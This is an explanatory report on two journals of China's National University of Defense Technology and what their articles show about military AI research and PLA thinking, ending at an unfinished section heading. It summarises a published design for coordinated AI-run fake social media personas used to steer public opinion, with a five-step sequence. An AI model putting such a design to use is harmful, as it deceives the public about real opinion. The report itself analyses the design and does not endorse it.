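# The National University of Defense Technology's Two Journals as Sources on Chinese Military AI

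## What are the two journals, and who publishes them?

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT, 国防科技大学) belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and is headquartered in Changsha. It publishes two journals that cover artificial intelligence (AI) and its military uses. The Journal of National University of Defense Technology (国防科技大学学报), or Journal of NUDT, is an engineering and science journal. National Defense Technology (国防科技) covers military technology, strategy and policy. Analysts outside China read both for signs of how the PLA intends to use AI.

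The university answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. It grew out of a military engineering academy that opened in Harbin in 1953, moved south to Changsha and became a defense technology university in 1978. In 2017 the Commission rebuilt it by merging the old university with four other military colleges, the meteorology and oceanography college of a fifth, and a research institute of the Commission's Equipment Development Department (席, *国防科技大学校长调整*, 2026). The university's doctoral prospectus (国防科技大学, *2026年博士研究生招生简章*, 2025) lists more than 7,000 teachers and researchers, who develop weapons as well as teach, and credits them with work on supercomputers, satellite navigation equipment, hypersonic propulsion and laser gyroscopes. Four of the university's colleges offer a doctorate in 军事智能 (military AI), open only to military personnel and the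 military's civilian employees.

Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's term for building AI into its forces and operations. It is the stage after mechanization and informatization (linking forces through information technology). The stages overlap. When Xi Jinping addressed the rebuilt university in July 2017, he still told it to prepare to win "informatized" local wars.

### The Journal of NUDT

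The academy founded the engineering journal, the *Journal of National University of Defense Technology*, in March 1956, while it was still in Harbin, according to the journal's profile on SciOpen, a Chinese publishing platform. The journal appears every two months, in Chinese, and is free to read. Chinese periodicals normally have a supervisor that answers for the publication and a sponsor that runs it, and the two are often separate organizations. This journal's supervisor is NUDT, and its sponsor is an NUDT department, the Center for Teaching and Research Support. The university also employs or trains many of the journal's authors.

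SciOpen lists Li Xiang as editor-in-chief. He has the same name as Major General Li Xiang (黎湘), who became president of NUDT in 2019 and whose doctoral students, according to the prospectus, work on "intelligent sensing and processing". By June 2026, Lei Yongjun, a specialist in solid rocket motors and aircraft structures, had replaced Li as president, according to 席. Li may still be the editor, or SciOpen's profile may be out of date.

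The journal's subjects include computer science, software, electronics, communications, aerospace, control, mechanical engineering, materials, atmospheric and marine science, mathematics, physics, chemistry and management science. The contents page for the issue of 28 December 2025, Journal of National University of Defense Technology's *Current Issue* (2025), includes a new network design for computing and control systems. Abstracts from the same issue in Journal of National University of Defense Technology (2025) describe a method for speeding up communication inside the university's Tianhe supercomputers, several studies of electric motors, and a design procedure that raised the maximum range of a long-range guided rocket by 16.7% in simulation. Several of these papers use machine learning, mostly as a tool for other engineering work.

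Two large international databases, Engineering Index (EI) and Scopus, cover the journal, as do the main Chinese ones, among them the Chinese Science Citation Database and China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese academic journals. It also has a place in *A Guide to the Core Journals of China*, a list that Chinese libraries and universities use to pick out the leading titles in each field. Its CiteScore for 2025 was 1.2. CiteScore is an average that Scopus calculates over four years:

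CiteScore 2025 = citations received in 2022–2025 by papers published in 2022–2025 ÷ number of those papers

A typical paper from those years had therefore collected about one citation by the end of 2025. That is low by the standards of international engineering journals, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the work. The journal publishes in Chinese, while most journals in Scopus publish in English and their authors seldom cite Chinese papers. The average also combines fields with very different citation habits, such as mathematics and materials science. And if NUDT's researchers keep their most sensitive results out of open journals, as one would expect of people who develop weapons, citation counts leave out those results.

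The journal's inclusion in EI, Scopus and the Chinese core lists indicates that it appears regularly and meets certain editorial standards, and SciOpen describes it as peer-reviewed. This makes it a research journal rather than a bulletin, but doesn't show that any particular article is correct, let alone that it states PLA policy.

Some articles in a university journal will have been written to advance a career. Applicants for a doctorate at NUDT can meet the academic entry requirement in five ways, one of which is to have had a paper published or accepted within the past five years, normally as first author. *“时代楷模”王戟同志先进事迹巡回报告综述* (张, 卫 and 许, 2026), in the PLA's newspaper, quotes a student of Wang Ji, a NUDT professor of software, who recalled Wang's advice that the final aim of research is combat power, not publication. Not all authors are officers. The university planned to admit 764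 civilian doctoral students in 2026, so a NUDT address under a title does not by itself show that the author is in the military.

### National Defense Technology

The second journal, *National Defense Science & Technology*, is harder to describe, and even its ownership is unclear. Its entry in Oriprobe, a commercial catalogue of Chinese journals, lists two organizers, the Academy of Military Sciences (the PLA's leading research body, which is separate from NUDT) and the general office of the National Defense Mobilization Commission. But the description in the same entry, a rough machine translation from Chinese, names the "University of Defense Technology" as the sponsor.

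The better evidence favors the university. Chinese index records for articles from 2024 list NUDT as the publishing body, under the longer Chinese name it used before 2017. Two articles with such records are a survey of American military AI and a paper on protecting defense inventions. The survey, *美军人工智能技术发展态势* (杨, 梁 et al., 2024), comes from a NUDT think tank on defense technology strategy. *国防科技创新成果保护现状问题及对策* (卢, 杨 and 秘, 2024), the paper on inventions, comes from the Academy of Military Sciences. The Academy therefore supplies some of the writers, but that does not make it the owner. The organizer line in the catalogue is probably a mistake, perhaps carried over from another periodical with a similar name. The university's old name suggests that nobody has updated the index record for some years either, and the record does not show which NUDT department runs the periodical.

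The founding date of National Defense Technology is also uncertain. Counting back one volume a year from volume 45 in 2024 gives 1980, but this is weak evidence because the same method gives 1979 for the Journal of NUDT (volume 47 in 2025), which dates from 1956. The Journal of NUDT evidently restarted its numbering soon after the academy became a university, and National Defense Technology could also have existed before its current numbering began. It had an issue 4 in 2024, so it publishes at least four issues a year.

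The catalogue entry, allowing for its translation, describes National Defense Technology as a general military science and technology periodical that aims to serve the modernization of the armed forces and to follow advanced weapons and defense technology around the world. Its intended readers are military personnel and scientists, teachers and researchers in the military field. Its contents fit this description. The first issue of 2016, whose contents are listed in Oriprobe's *National Defense Science & Technology* (2016), opens with short pieces on space, covering microsatellites and civil-military integration, military uses of satellite navigation, emergency launch systems, and communication satellites for the army. Most are three to six pages long, while papers in the engineering journal commonly run to ten or more. National Defense Technology also regularly publishes commentary on foreign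 forces. For instance, *美国太空军条令出版物2-0《情报》述评*, by 魏 and 陈 (2024), studies the US Space Force's intelligence doctrine for lessons that China might use. 魏 and 陈 work at NUDT's College of Foreign Languages in Nanjing.

The index records list an impact factor of 0.646 for National Defense Technology and coverage in the China Scientific and Technical Papers and Citations Database (CSTPCD). An impact factor is the average number of citations in one year to articles from the previous two years. It cannot be compared with the Journal of NUDT's CiteScore of 1.2, because the two measures use different time spans and databases. It is also of little help in judging policy articles, which may be read by officers who never cite them. Neither the catalogue entry nor the index records describe National Defense Technology as peer-reviewed. It may still use reviewers, but the omission is a reason not to assume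 that it follows the same process as the Journal of NUDT.

### How a manuscript reaches print

In China, editors and reviewers judge the quality of a paper on a defense subject, and the author's employer usually conducts a secrecy review to confirm that it contains no state secrets. The rules below come from other Chinese defense journals and are included for comparison. Those of the two NUDT journals may differ in detail.

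The closest parallel is 海军航空工程学院学报, a journal sponsored by another PLA academy, the Naval Aeronautical Engineering Academy. Authors had to protect state and military secrets and supply a certificate from the responsible department of their institution stating that the paper was fit for open publication. Those submitting on paper sent two copies, one without their details, which suggests that reviewers were not told who wrote the paper. The academy has since become the Naval Aviation University, so these rules are some years old.

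Systems Engineering and Electronics (系统工程与电子技术) has published its procedure in more detail. It is not a PLA university journal, but 系统工程与电子技术's *Consultants of the Editorial Committee* include people from China's state aerospace and defense electronics corporations, and its subjects overlap with those of the Journal of NUDT. According to 系统工程与电子技术's *投稿须知*, the notice to authors, the steps are these:

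1. Before submitting, the author obtains a certificate from the employer's secrecy department.
2. An author who does not yet have one may upload a signed pledge instead. The online system accepts no manuscript without one or the other.
3. The author posts the original certificate to the editors before the paper goes out to reviewers.

In the certificate, 系统工程与电子技术's *保密审查* (2026), the employer confirms that neither the paper nor the funded project behind it contains state secrets, "work secrets" or sensitive internal information. The first author and the author's supervisor sign the form, and the secrecy department of the first author's institution stamps it. If the stamp and the paper show different names because the institution uses one name internally and another in public, the author has to prove that both names refer to the same body. The notice offers a pledge, 系统工程与电子技术's *投稿承诺书* (2026),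 to authors who have not yet gone through secrecy review, but authors who sign it declare that their institution has already issued the certificate.

Some employers review the quality of the work as well as secrecy at this stage. A model form from the journal High Power Laser and Particle Beams (强激光与粒子束), *《保密审查证明》表* (2025), describes a review that usually has three levels. The head of the author's section or research group comments first, then a more senior manager or an expert, and finally the institution's secrecy office. The managers comment on secrecy and on whether the work is complete, how good the results are and whether the data are reliable. Institutions with their own procedure follow that instead.

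If NUDT's journals work in a similar way, the author's institution makes the main decision about what outsiders may read, before an editor accepts the paper. For an author at NUDT, that institution is also the publisher, while for the three authors from the Academy of Military Sciences it would be the Academy. The survey by 杨 and colleagues acknowledges a military research grant from the National Social Science Fund with crosses in place of several characters of the project number, which may reflect such caution.

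### Similar titles

Readers who rely on English translations can easily mistake another journal for 国防科技. Its title appears in English as National Defense Technology and as National Defense Science & Technology, and machine translation shortens it to "Defense Technology". That is almost identical to the title of KeAi's *Defence Technology* (防务技术), an unrelated English-language monthly. The China Ordnance Society publishes that monthly and, according to KeAi's *Open Access* page, is responsible for its peer review. It began in 2005 as the English edition of the Society's Journal of China Ordnance and took its present name in 2013, according to 万维书刊网's *防务技术(英文版)*.

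People who search in Chinese for 国防科技 may mistakenly pick up Defence Science & Technology Industry (国防科技工业), because its title contains the same four characters. It is a monthly magazine from the news center of the state regulator of the defense industry. A standardization institute of the ordnance industry produces another title, which the machine-translated description in Oriprobe's *Technology Foundation of National Defence* also calls "Defense Technology." Modern Defense Technology (现代防御技术) is also a separate journal.

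| English title | Chinese title | Publishing body | ISSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of National University of Defense Technology | 国防科技大学学报 | NUDT | 1001-2486 |
| National Defense Technology; National Defense Science & Technology | 国防科技 | NUDT | 1671-4547 |
| Defence Technology | 防务技术 | China Ordnance Society | 2214-9147 |
| Defence Science & Technology Industry | 国防科技工业 | News center of the state defense industry regulator | 1009-5225 |
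| Technology Foundation of National Defence | 国防技术基础 | Ordnance industry standardization institute | 1671-0177 |

The university's name can also cause confusion. Oriprobe's machine-translated entry for the engineering journal, the *Journal of National University of Defense Technology*, names the sponsor as the "National Defense University", which is a different PLA institution, in Beijing. A reference to "Defense Technology" alone could mean any of three periodicals in the table, so the safest way to check a citation is by the Chinese title or the ISSN (international serial number).

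## What AI and autonomy research does the Journal of NUDT publish?

The Journal of NUDT prints AI research alongside a larger amount of conventional engineering. The issue of December 2025 (volume 47, issue 6) lists 27 articles, of which 12 concern AI or autonomy and 15 do not. An article counts as AI or autonomy here if its abstract or keywords include at least one of the following:

- machine learning as part of the method
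- hardware or software for running AI models
- sensing, communication or control for machines that operate without a person at the controls

| Section of the issue | Articles | AI or autonomy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems and technology | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Monitoring of electric machines | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Aerospace and materials | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Control, communications and electronics | 9 | 3 | 6 |
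| Total | 27 | 12 | 15 |

AI or autonomy is the main subject of seven of the 12 papers. Two of these are about running AI models on limited hardware. One describes a method for dividing the work of a large language model so that the graphics processor handles the operations that suit it best. With 75% of the weights of the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on the graphics processor, the method produced the first word of an answer almost twice as fast as existing software. The other paper describes a way to speed up LUNA, a Chinese AI chip, by up to 29%. The remaining five cover measuring a ship's position from an aircraft, detecting drones, recognizing walls and windows in 3D models of buildings, keeping a group of machines in formation, and networks for unmanned systems.

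The other five articles are about using machine learning for ordinary engineering problems, two in communications networks and three in electric motors and power converters. For example, a routing method based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error, guided by rewards) cut the load on a network's busiest link by 21–35% in simulation. The 15 articles outside the count are on topics such as shock waves, composite materials, ship corrosion and radiation effects on memory chips.

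The total depends on the rule for which articles count. Two of the excluded articles, including the one on the guided rocket, use the results of slow simulations to fit a faster approximation, a method mathematically close to machine learning. Including them would raise the count to 14, while excluding the five articles that use machine learning only as a tool would lower it to seven. A single issue is a small sample, and the themed section on electric machines probably makes this one less typical.

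### Measuring a ship's position with one camera

An aircraft that lands on a ship by camera has to know the ship's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the aircraft. Most methods compare the camera image with an accurate 3D model of the ship. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Monocular pose measurement method for inaccurate 3D model of a target*, address the case where the model is wrong, either because the real object differs from its design or because the target is sensitive and no accurate model is available. All the authors work at NUDT's College of Aerospace Science and Engineering. Their method corrects the model and the pose together, as the camera moves:

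1. A set of 13 keypoints on the ship serves as the 3D model.
2. A neural network finds the ship in the first image, and a tracking algorithm follows it through later ones. A second network, designed originally for human poses, locates the 13 keypoints in each image.
3. A standard geometric calculation matches the keypoints in the image to those in the model and gives a first estimate of the pose.
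4. The program then adjusts the pose while holding the model fixed, and adjusts the model while holding the pose fixed. It rejects any correction that moves a keypoint further than a set limit.
5. To keep up with the video, the program makes these corrections only on selected images, in a sliding window of 20. For the other images it repeats the calculation in step 3 with the corrected model.

Step 4 relies on lines of sight. If the model and the poses were perfect, the lines from the camera to the same keypoint in different images would all meet at one point. The program therefore minimizes the distance between each keypoint and its lines of sight, which comes from this error:

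e = (I − V)(RP + t), where V = vvᵀ / (vᵀv)

P is the keypoint's position on the ship, R and t are the rotation and translation of the pose, and v is the direction in which the camera sees the keypoint. RP + t is the keypoint's position relative to the camera. Multiplying by V keeps only the part of that position along the line of sight, so multiplying by I − V keeps only the part at right angles to it. The length of that part is the keypoint's distance from the line of sight.

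Guo and colleagues also reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that each keypoint lies on its line of sight from the first image, so one number fixes its position instead of three. For M images and N keypoints, the unknowns fall from 6(M − 1) + 3N to 6(M − 1) + N. With 20 images and 13 keypoints, they fall from 153 to 127.

The researchers ran two kinds of tests, both simulated. In the first, they simulated an aircraft flying around a ship and added errors of 2–3 meters to each coordinate of the model's keypoints, as well as random errors to the keypoints' positions in the image. In the second, they rendered images of a ship with graphics software and let the neural network find the keypoints, using 1,000 randomly altered versions of the model. The table compares the mean errors of the standard calculation with those of the new method. The position error is a percentage of the distance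 to the ship.

| Test | Rotation error | Position error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated keypoints, no image error | 0.89° → 0.58° | 0.81% → 0.55% | 4.34 m → 0.67 m |
| Simulated keypoints, image error of 2 pixels | 1.02° → 0.87° | 0.93% → 0.87% | 4.34 m → 2.06 m |
| Rendered images | 1.41° → 1.28° | 1.24% → 1.14% | 4.35 m → 3.40 m |

The method helps most when the keypoints in the image are exact. On the rendered images, the test closest to real use, it reduced rotation and position errors by only 8–9%. A position error of 1.14% is about 11 meters at a distance of 1 kilometer. In the simulated-keypoint tests, the program also started from the true pose in the first image, which a real aircraft would not have. Speed is less of a problem, since the program took about 32 milliseconds per image on a computer with a consumer graphics card, fast enough for video at 30 images a second.

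Guo and colleagues say the method is for landing on a ship, and that it also suits other meetings between moving platforms, such as spacecraft docking. They don't mention combat. Errors of several meters are much larger than one would expect in a navy's model of its own ship, so the method might also suit a foreign ship known mainly from photographs, though this is only an inference.

### Finding small drones in infrared images

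A distant drone covers only a few pixels of an infrared image and shows almost no texture. Neural networks usually shrink an image as they process it, so the later layers, which recognize objects, may have lost the drone. The early layers keep fine detail but recognize little. In *Multi-scale learning algorithm for infrared UAV target detection*, Zuo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) merge features from early and late layers in the middle part of the network, and add a module that learns to pick out targets at several scales.

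Zuo and colleagues also change how the network learns to draw a box around a drone. Detectors commonly measure the quality of a box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The same error lowers IoU more for a small target than for a large one. Shifting a 100-by-100-pixel box sideways by 5 pixels gives an IoU of 0.90, but the same shift gives only 0.33 for a 10-by-10 box. They replace one variant of the measure, CIoU, with another, SIoU, which also accounts for the direction in which the predicted box is off. In their experiments the new detector was more accurate than other infrared detectors, and they judge it good enough for practical use, though the abstract gives no figures.

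The authors work at NUDT's College of Intelligence Science and Technology. Their work on spotting small drones could be useful for air defense, but also for airports and prisons.

### Keeping a drone swarm connected

Two articles from 2026 deal with communication within drone swarms. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Application of convolutional temporal fusion networks in spectrum optimization for UAV swarms*, let each drone learn how to use the available radio spectrum while the swarm's tasks and the interference around it keep changing. One neural network extracts local patterns from what the drone observes, and a second, with a form of memory, follows how they change over time. The drone then chooses an action with a double deep Q-network, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term value, Q, of each possible action. In its standard form, the network learns by moving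 its estimate for the action just taken toward this target:

target = r + γ × Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁ in state s′

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Network Q₁ picks the next action and network Q₂ estimates its value. If a single network did both, it would tend to pick actions whose value it had overestimated.

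Each drone keeps learning during operation and decides from its own observations alone, so the swarm does not need a central controller to assign frequencies. In simulation, the method was stable and used the spectrum more efficiently than conventional methods. The authors belong to NUDT's 63rd Research Institute in Nanjing, and one is also affiliated with a civilian university. NUDT's research fund paid for the work. The abstract mentions only "interference", which could mean enemy jamming or crowded airwaves.

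Gan, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more explicit in *Software-defined resilient networking architecture for UAV swarms*. Their swarm faces "soft and hard-kill threats", meaning attacks that disable drones, for example by jamming, and attacks that physically destroy them. When drones drop out, the rest have to rebuild the network. To manage this, they combine central and local control and let the authority to direct the network pass from one drone to another. They also compare having a lost drone's neighbors take over its connections with having a controller assign replacements from a shared pool.

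When the simulated swarm lost only a few drones, leaving the repair to neighbors was 38.5% faster on average than using the pool. With heavier losses, a combination of central and local controllers was fastest. Under constant electromagnetic interference, the combination took 18.3% less time than purely local control. The authors are from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a civilian university, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China funded them. The article with the clearest combat scenario is the one without a military author, so an author's employer is a poor guide to whether a paper has a military purpose.

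### A network for unmanned machines

An unmanned vehicle needs sensor data to reach its computers, and commands to reach its motors, quickly and on time. *Research progress on new computing-controlled network architecture and key technologies* (Yang, Dong et al., 2025) proposes a "computing and control network", or C2N, for this traffic. The paper opens the December 2025 issue, and its keywords include "intelligent unmanned", "low latency" and "determinism", which here means that a message arrives within a known time.

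The design has three main elements. The first is an improved data link layer, which carries data between directly connected devices. The second is a version of remote direct memory access adapted for sensors and controllers, which lets one device read or write another's memory without involving its main processor. The third is middleware, software that offers sensing and control functions to other programs as services. The article reviews existing research and reports tests by NUDT's network chip and system team, but the abstract doesn't give the results. Its authors work at NUDT's College of Computer Science and Technology and the 63rd Research Institute.

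Yang and colleagues hope their work will help China lead in "high-end equipment systems". "Equipment" is the usual English translation of 装备, the PLA's general word for weapons and other materiel, but the term also covers industrial machinery. A military use is likely, given the authors' employer and the keyword, but they do not state one in the abstract.

### What an article reveals about its authors

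Articles like these are good evidence of what a research group can do and what interests it. They are more informative when read with the group's other work. For example, Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 article on the automatic landing of shipborne aircraft and several on estimating the pose of satellites. They also thank a doctoral student in NUDT's image measurement laboratory for help with the simulated images. These citations and the acknowledgment suggest a continuing line of research rather than a single project.

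The articles contain much less information about whether the PLA uses the technology. Guo and colleagues specify their processor and the number of keypoints, but not a type of aircraft or ship, and they report no flight tests. The grants do not show what the PLA considers important. The National Natural Science Foundation and Hunan province funded Guo and colleagues, but the records give only project numbers, not amounts. NUDT itself funded the work on spectrum by Chen and colleagues, but that does not show that the PLA decided to buy the technology. Technical papers of this kind also do not set out doctrine, such as when a commander may use a swarm or who approves its targets.

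Some articles have no NUDT authors. The issue that contains the two swarm articles opens with *Key technologies and evolutionary development of space-based constellations for electromagnetic environment sensing* by Guo, Yao and colleagues (2026), who work at a radio propagation institute in Qingdao and universities in Harbin and Beijing. Analysts who use the journal to study the PLA, as the American think tank RAND did in a 2026 review, therefore need to check each author's affiliation.

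The research is also older than the issue's cover date. The journal received the article on measuring a ship's position in May 2024 and the one on detecting drones in September 2024, and printed both in December 2025. The article numbers appear to include the month of receipt, which ranges from September 2023 to June 2025 in this issue. The journal published most of the computing articles six to nine months after receiving them, but took more than two years to publish some in aerospace and control.

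## What does National Defense Technology say about AI in war?

National Defense Technology publishes much more about how Chinese specialists expect AI to change war than the engineering journal, which has little on the subject. Its contributors write about the American military, autonomous weapons, future war, language models and the steering of public opinion online. Many of them work outside NUDT, at the Academy of Military Sciences, defense companies or civilian universities.

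Articles in *National Defense Technology* describe what foreign militaries are doing and recommend what the PLA should do, often in the same article. Neither is doctrine, the official guidance that tells commanders how to fight. The PLA does not publish most of its doctrine on AI. According to Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare by June 2024. Outsiders therefore have no official text to check an article against. A recommendation shows that its author wanted the PLA to do something, and perhaps that the PLA was not yet doing enough of it.

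### Studies of the American military

Chinese articles on a foreign military often end with its 启示 ("lessons" or "implications"), where they move from description to advice. An August 2020 article by Zeng Zilin includes the word in its title, which lists the measures, challenges and implications of the American effort to put AI to military use. The English version of the title refers to the "U.S. Army", but the Chinese term, 美军, covers all the American armed forces.

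Zeng called the AI of the time "weak", meaning suited to specific tasks with clear requirements and boundaries. According to Bresnick, who read the full article, Zeng also thought that AI struggled to grasp abstract concepts, reason independently and make decisions, and that it might fail when battlefield conditions changed. These limits applied to Chinese systems as much as to American ones. Bresnick notes that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career in China, so a study of American difficulties may also have been a safe way to raise Chinese ones. AI models now reason far better than they did in 2020, so the article is useful mainly as a record of what a Chinese analyst thought then.

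The survey from NUDT's think tank on defense technology strategy is more descriptive, and its abstract contains no advice to the PLA. In *The development status of U.S. military artificial intelligence technology*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) examined American strategy, project spending and academic output. According to the abstract, the US military has a comprehensive strategy, keeps investing heavily, and "still" (仍) has a relative advantage in top and original results. The word "still" suggests that they expect the lead to shrink. They also describe AI as a main focus of American efforts to improve joint operations, in which the different services fight together. Research output is only a rough guide to military strength, since a country can lead in publications but be slow to put the technology into service.

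Shu Zhe (束哲), who co-wrote the survey, shares a name with the co-author of a 2023 article in the newspaper PLA Daily and is probably the same person. That article judged the full military use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other media) to be "relatively far away". *The Rise of Generative AI* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2023) reports that the article cited a shortage of relevant training data, ethical problems and people's reluctance to trust models whose workings they cannot see. If this is the same Shu Zhe, Shu considers the Americans ahead but also doubted that anyone would fully adopt the technology soon.

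Wu Ji, another co-author of the 2024 survey, is also credited on a more optimistic article from August 2022, *The Development of New-Generation AI and Its Military Impacts*. Bresnick cites its prediction that soldiers and intelligent systems will "seamlessly collaborate", which would let forces on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere operate together. The forecast is about advanced militaries in general and does not establish that the PLA has such systems or has decided how to use them.

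### Autonomous weapons and the limits of AI

In August 2021 the journal published at least two articles about restraints on military AI. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang analyzed arms control for lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Bresnick cites them as predicting that autonomous machines would greatly reduce the number of people on the battlefield and extend the area over which forces fight. But they were also among a group of authors who thought that AI was developing slowly and that increasingly complicated systems would remain unreliable and fragile. Such systems could cause accidents or lead a country to misjudge an opponent.

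The two predictions together support arms control, because weapons that are both widespread and unreliable endanger everyone, including the country that fields them. They could equally justify spending more on reliability. Bresnick uses the article for its technical points rather than its position on a treaty, and often cites it together with others, so the wording of a summary may fit one of those better. The summary is therefore weak evidence of what Niu and Wang wanted China to accept in negotiations, and it doesn't show what the Chinese government would accept.

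Xue Ying and Fang Chao, of the Laboratory for High Technology at Tsinghua University, a civilian university in Beijing, wrote about the limits of military applications of AI. They shared Zeng's worry that the systems were not robust or secure enough for the uncertainty of battle. They also judged that, compared with other military powers, "military intelligence in China is still in its infancy." "Military intelligence" here almost certainly means military AI, not spying.

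Bresnick thinks Xue and Fang may have overstated China's weakness. Researchers at a civilian laboratory probably know little about secret military projects, and describing their field as in its infancy could help them argue for funding. The sentence is still informative because a PLA university's journal printed it, so open discussion of Chinese shortcomings was evidently possible in 2021, at least in general terms.

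### Future war and military research

Tong and Huang (2024), in *Offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare*, are more abstract. They work at the Southwest Technology and Engineering Research Institute in Chongqing, and their article appeared in issue 6 of 2024. To improve China's ability to win future wars, they examine three relationships:

- between fighting with AI and winning with it
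- between attack and defense when both use AI
- between 智能 and 人工, the two halves of the Chinese term for artificial intelligence

The English abstract translates the last pair as "intelligence and artificiality". But 人工 can also mean work done by people, so the pair may be a play on words about how humans and machines should divide the work.

Tong and Huang then examine combat scenarios, equipment and new technologies to find what they call the "balance point" of intelligent war. They conclude that China should speed up the building of AI-equipped forces and of attack and defense systems. The abstract names no weapon, unit or deadline. This is clearly a recommendation, and it comes from authors outside the university. Their call to go faster implies that they were dissatisfied with the pace in 2024, but it doesn't show how far the PLA had come.

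Other authors apply AI to the study of war. *Change and development of military research paradigm in the age of intelligence* (2024) is by Yang, Li and Zhou, who work at an institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds warships for the Chinese navy. They use "paradigm" to mean the way a country carries out military research, and they consider six parts of it: the subjects of study, the tools, the people who do the work, how those people are organized, the path a project follows, and how its results reach users.

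The paper proposes introducing AI into the existing military research system and changing it from within, rather than building a new one. AI would become part of the basic infrastructure, and China would plan new methods early to gain an advantage over its rivals. This too is advice, as the abstract describes what military research should look like and does not report that any institute has reorganized itself this way.

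### Language models in research and publicity

Issue 3 of 2024 contains at least three articles on generative AI, including the ChatBIT paper by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*. Two others are about office work rather than combat.

Wu, Guo and Hou (2024), of the Academy of Military Sciences' information research center, consider how analysts might use AI to study public video and sound recordings in *多模态大语言模型对开源声像信息研究的影响*. Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text, which could help researchers who follow foreign defense technology and face a growing mass of short videos. The paper compares several models, proposes uses for them, and concludes that they are not yet ready for direct use but will reshape the work. It also warns that the models' ability to generate material will make the work much harder, presumably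 because analysts will have to deal with convincing fakes.

The assessment of readiness dates from early or mid-2024, and multimodal models have improved greatly since then. The warning about generated material is less dated. It also shows that PLA researchers worry that AI could be used to deceive them, as well as seeing it as a tool they could use.

In *Generation path of popular science content based on generative artificial intelligence*, Li, Fu and Liu (2024) of NUDT's College of Electronic Science and Technology explain how to use generative AI to produce popular material about defense science. They tried both Chinese and foreign tools. For text they used the American ChatGPT and Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. For pictures they used Baidu's Yige and Stable Diffusion, a foreign image generator whose developers made it freely available. They then set out a general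 procedure, the problems they met and possible solutions.

### Li Bicheng's plan for online personas

Li Bicheng, who spent a long career at PLA research institutions, published at least three articles in National Defense Technology on influencing public opinion online, according to *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress. In the first article, from October 2016, Li called for better "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance".

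The best-known article appeared in June 2019, with Hu Huaping and Xiong Yao as co-authors. It addressed a weakness of automated social media accounts. Their posts sounded mechanical and did not reflect a person's character, job or age, so it was easy to spot and delete them. The proposed remedy was a network of software agents, each of which would behave like a particular person. Marcellino and colleagues list five capabilities, which form a sequence:

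1. The system receives orders from a command center, along with a picture of current public opinion.
2. It chooses a text-generating model to suit the topic, style and emotional tone in the orders, and writes posts that fit a persona's character.
3. It adjusts the timing and method as opinion online changes.
4. It publishes the posts, following the habits set for the persona.
5. It coordinates several agents, so that their posts support the same aim.

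This would be a form of astroturfing, in which a few people use many fake accounts to create the appearance of wide public agreement. In October 2020, Li, Xiong and two others developed the idea into a fuller system, in which one part trained the models and wrote the posts and another decided when and how to deliver them to websites.

RAND has treated these articles as important. Marcellino and colleagues argue that Li foresaw what large language models would make possible. Such models can do the writing in step 2, and might also help with timing, publication and coordination. RAND's researchers conclude that Li has "likely" helped the PLA use AI to manipulate social media. *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*, a commentary in Time by Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (2023), went further. It called Li "the ultimate insider" and treated the articles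 as an early sign of a flood of AI-assisted Chinese influence operations. RAND also published *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, a 183-page report by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues on how the PLA has developed its approach to online influence.

The strongest support for RAND's reading is that one of Li's co-authors on the 2019 article worked at Base 311, the only PLA unit that RAND knows to specialize in influence operations. A design is more likely to be used when someone from the unit that would use it helps write it. Li also kept working on the problem, and in January 2023 Li and a colleague published a method for putting emotion into generated text. But the method relied on BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that was by then well behind the best.

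None of this shows that the PLA built the system. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission in February 2024 that there was no direct evidence of the PLA using generative AI for online influence operations. The testimony also makes it less clear that Li was an insider, since Li had become a professor at Huaqiao University and no longer claimed a PLA affiliation, though Li still wrote with PLA researchers and received PLA funding.

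RAND's presentation also adds to the originals. The Time commentary gives China's handling of COVID-19 as an example of an issue on which the personas could shape opinion, but that example cannot come from the original article, which was published in June 2019, before the pandemic. Marcellino and colleagues adapted a diagram from the 2020 article and labeled it a vision for "generative AI–driven" manipulation, while the later testimony calls the same diagram "AI-driven". The Chinese title of the 2020 article describes a model for simulation (仿真推演), so the model may have been meant for exercises or experiments as well as live operations. The five capabilities do not specify a foreign audience, and Chinese officials also use the term "public opinion guidance" for managing opinion at home.

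In October 2018, the journal published an article by Liu Huiyan and three co-authors at Base 311, an operational unit, on equipment for "cognitive domain operations", the PLA's term for efforts to influence how people think and decide. They urged faster research on tools for posting propaganda in real time, generating artificial voices and tracking internet users' moods. The article mentions social media platforms popular in Taiwan, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks it probably reflected preparations to interfere in Taiwan's elections that November. Taiwan later accused Base 311's parent force of such interference but published no specific evidence. The call for faster research suggests that, a month before the vote, Liu's team still lacked some of the tools it wanted.

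## How have Western analysts used the journals, and do their readings hold up?

CSET and RAND have both used Chinese journals to study how the PLA's specialists think about AI. CSET found many worries about risk, while RAND found few of the kind that Western experts discuss most. Their findings may differ partly because they read different material. News coverage of a chatbot called ChatBIT relied on a single article in National Defense Technology and reported some of the article's details differently.

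### CSET's study of obstacles

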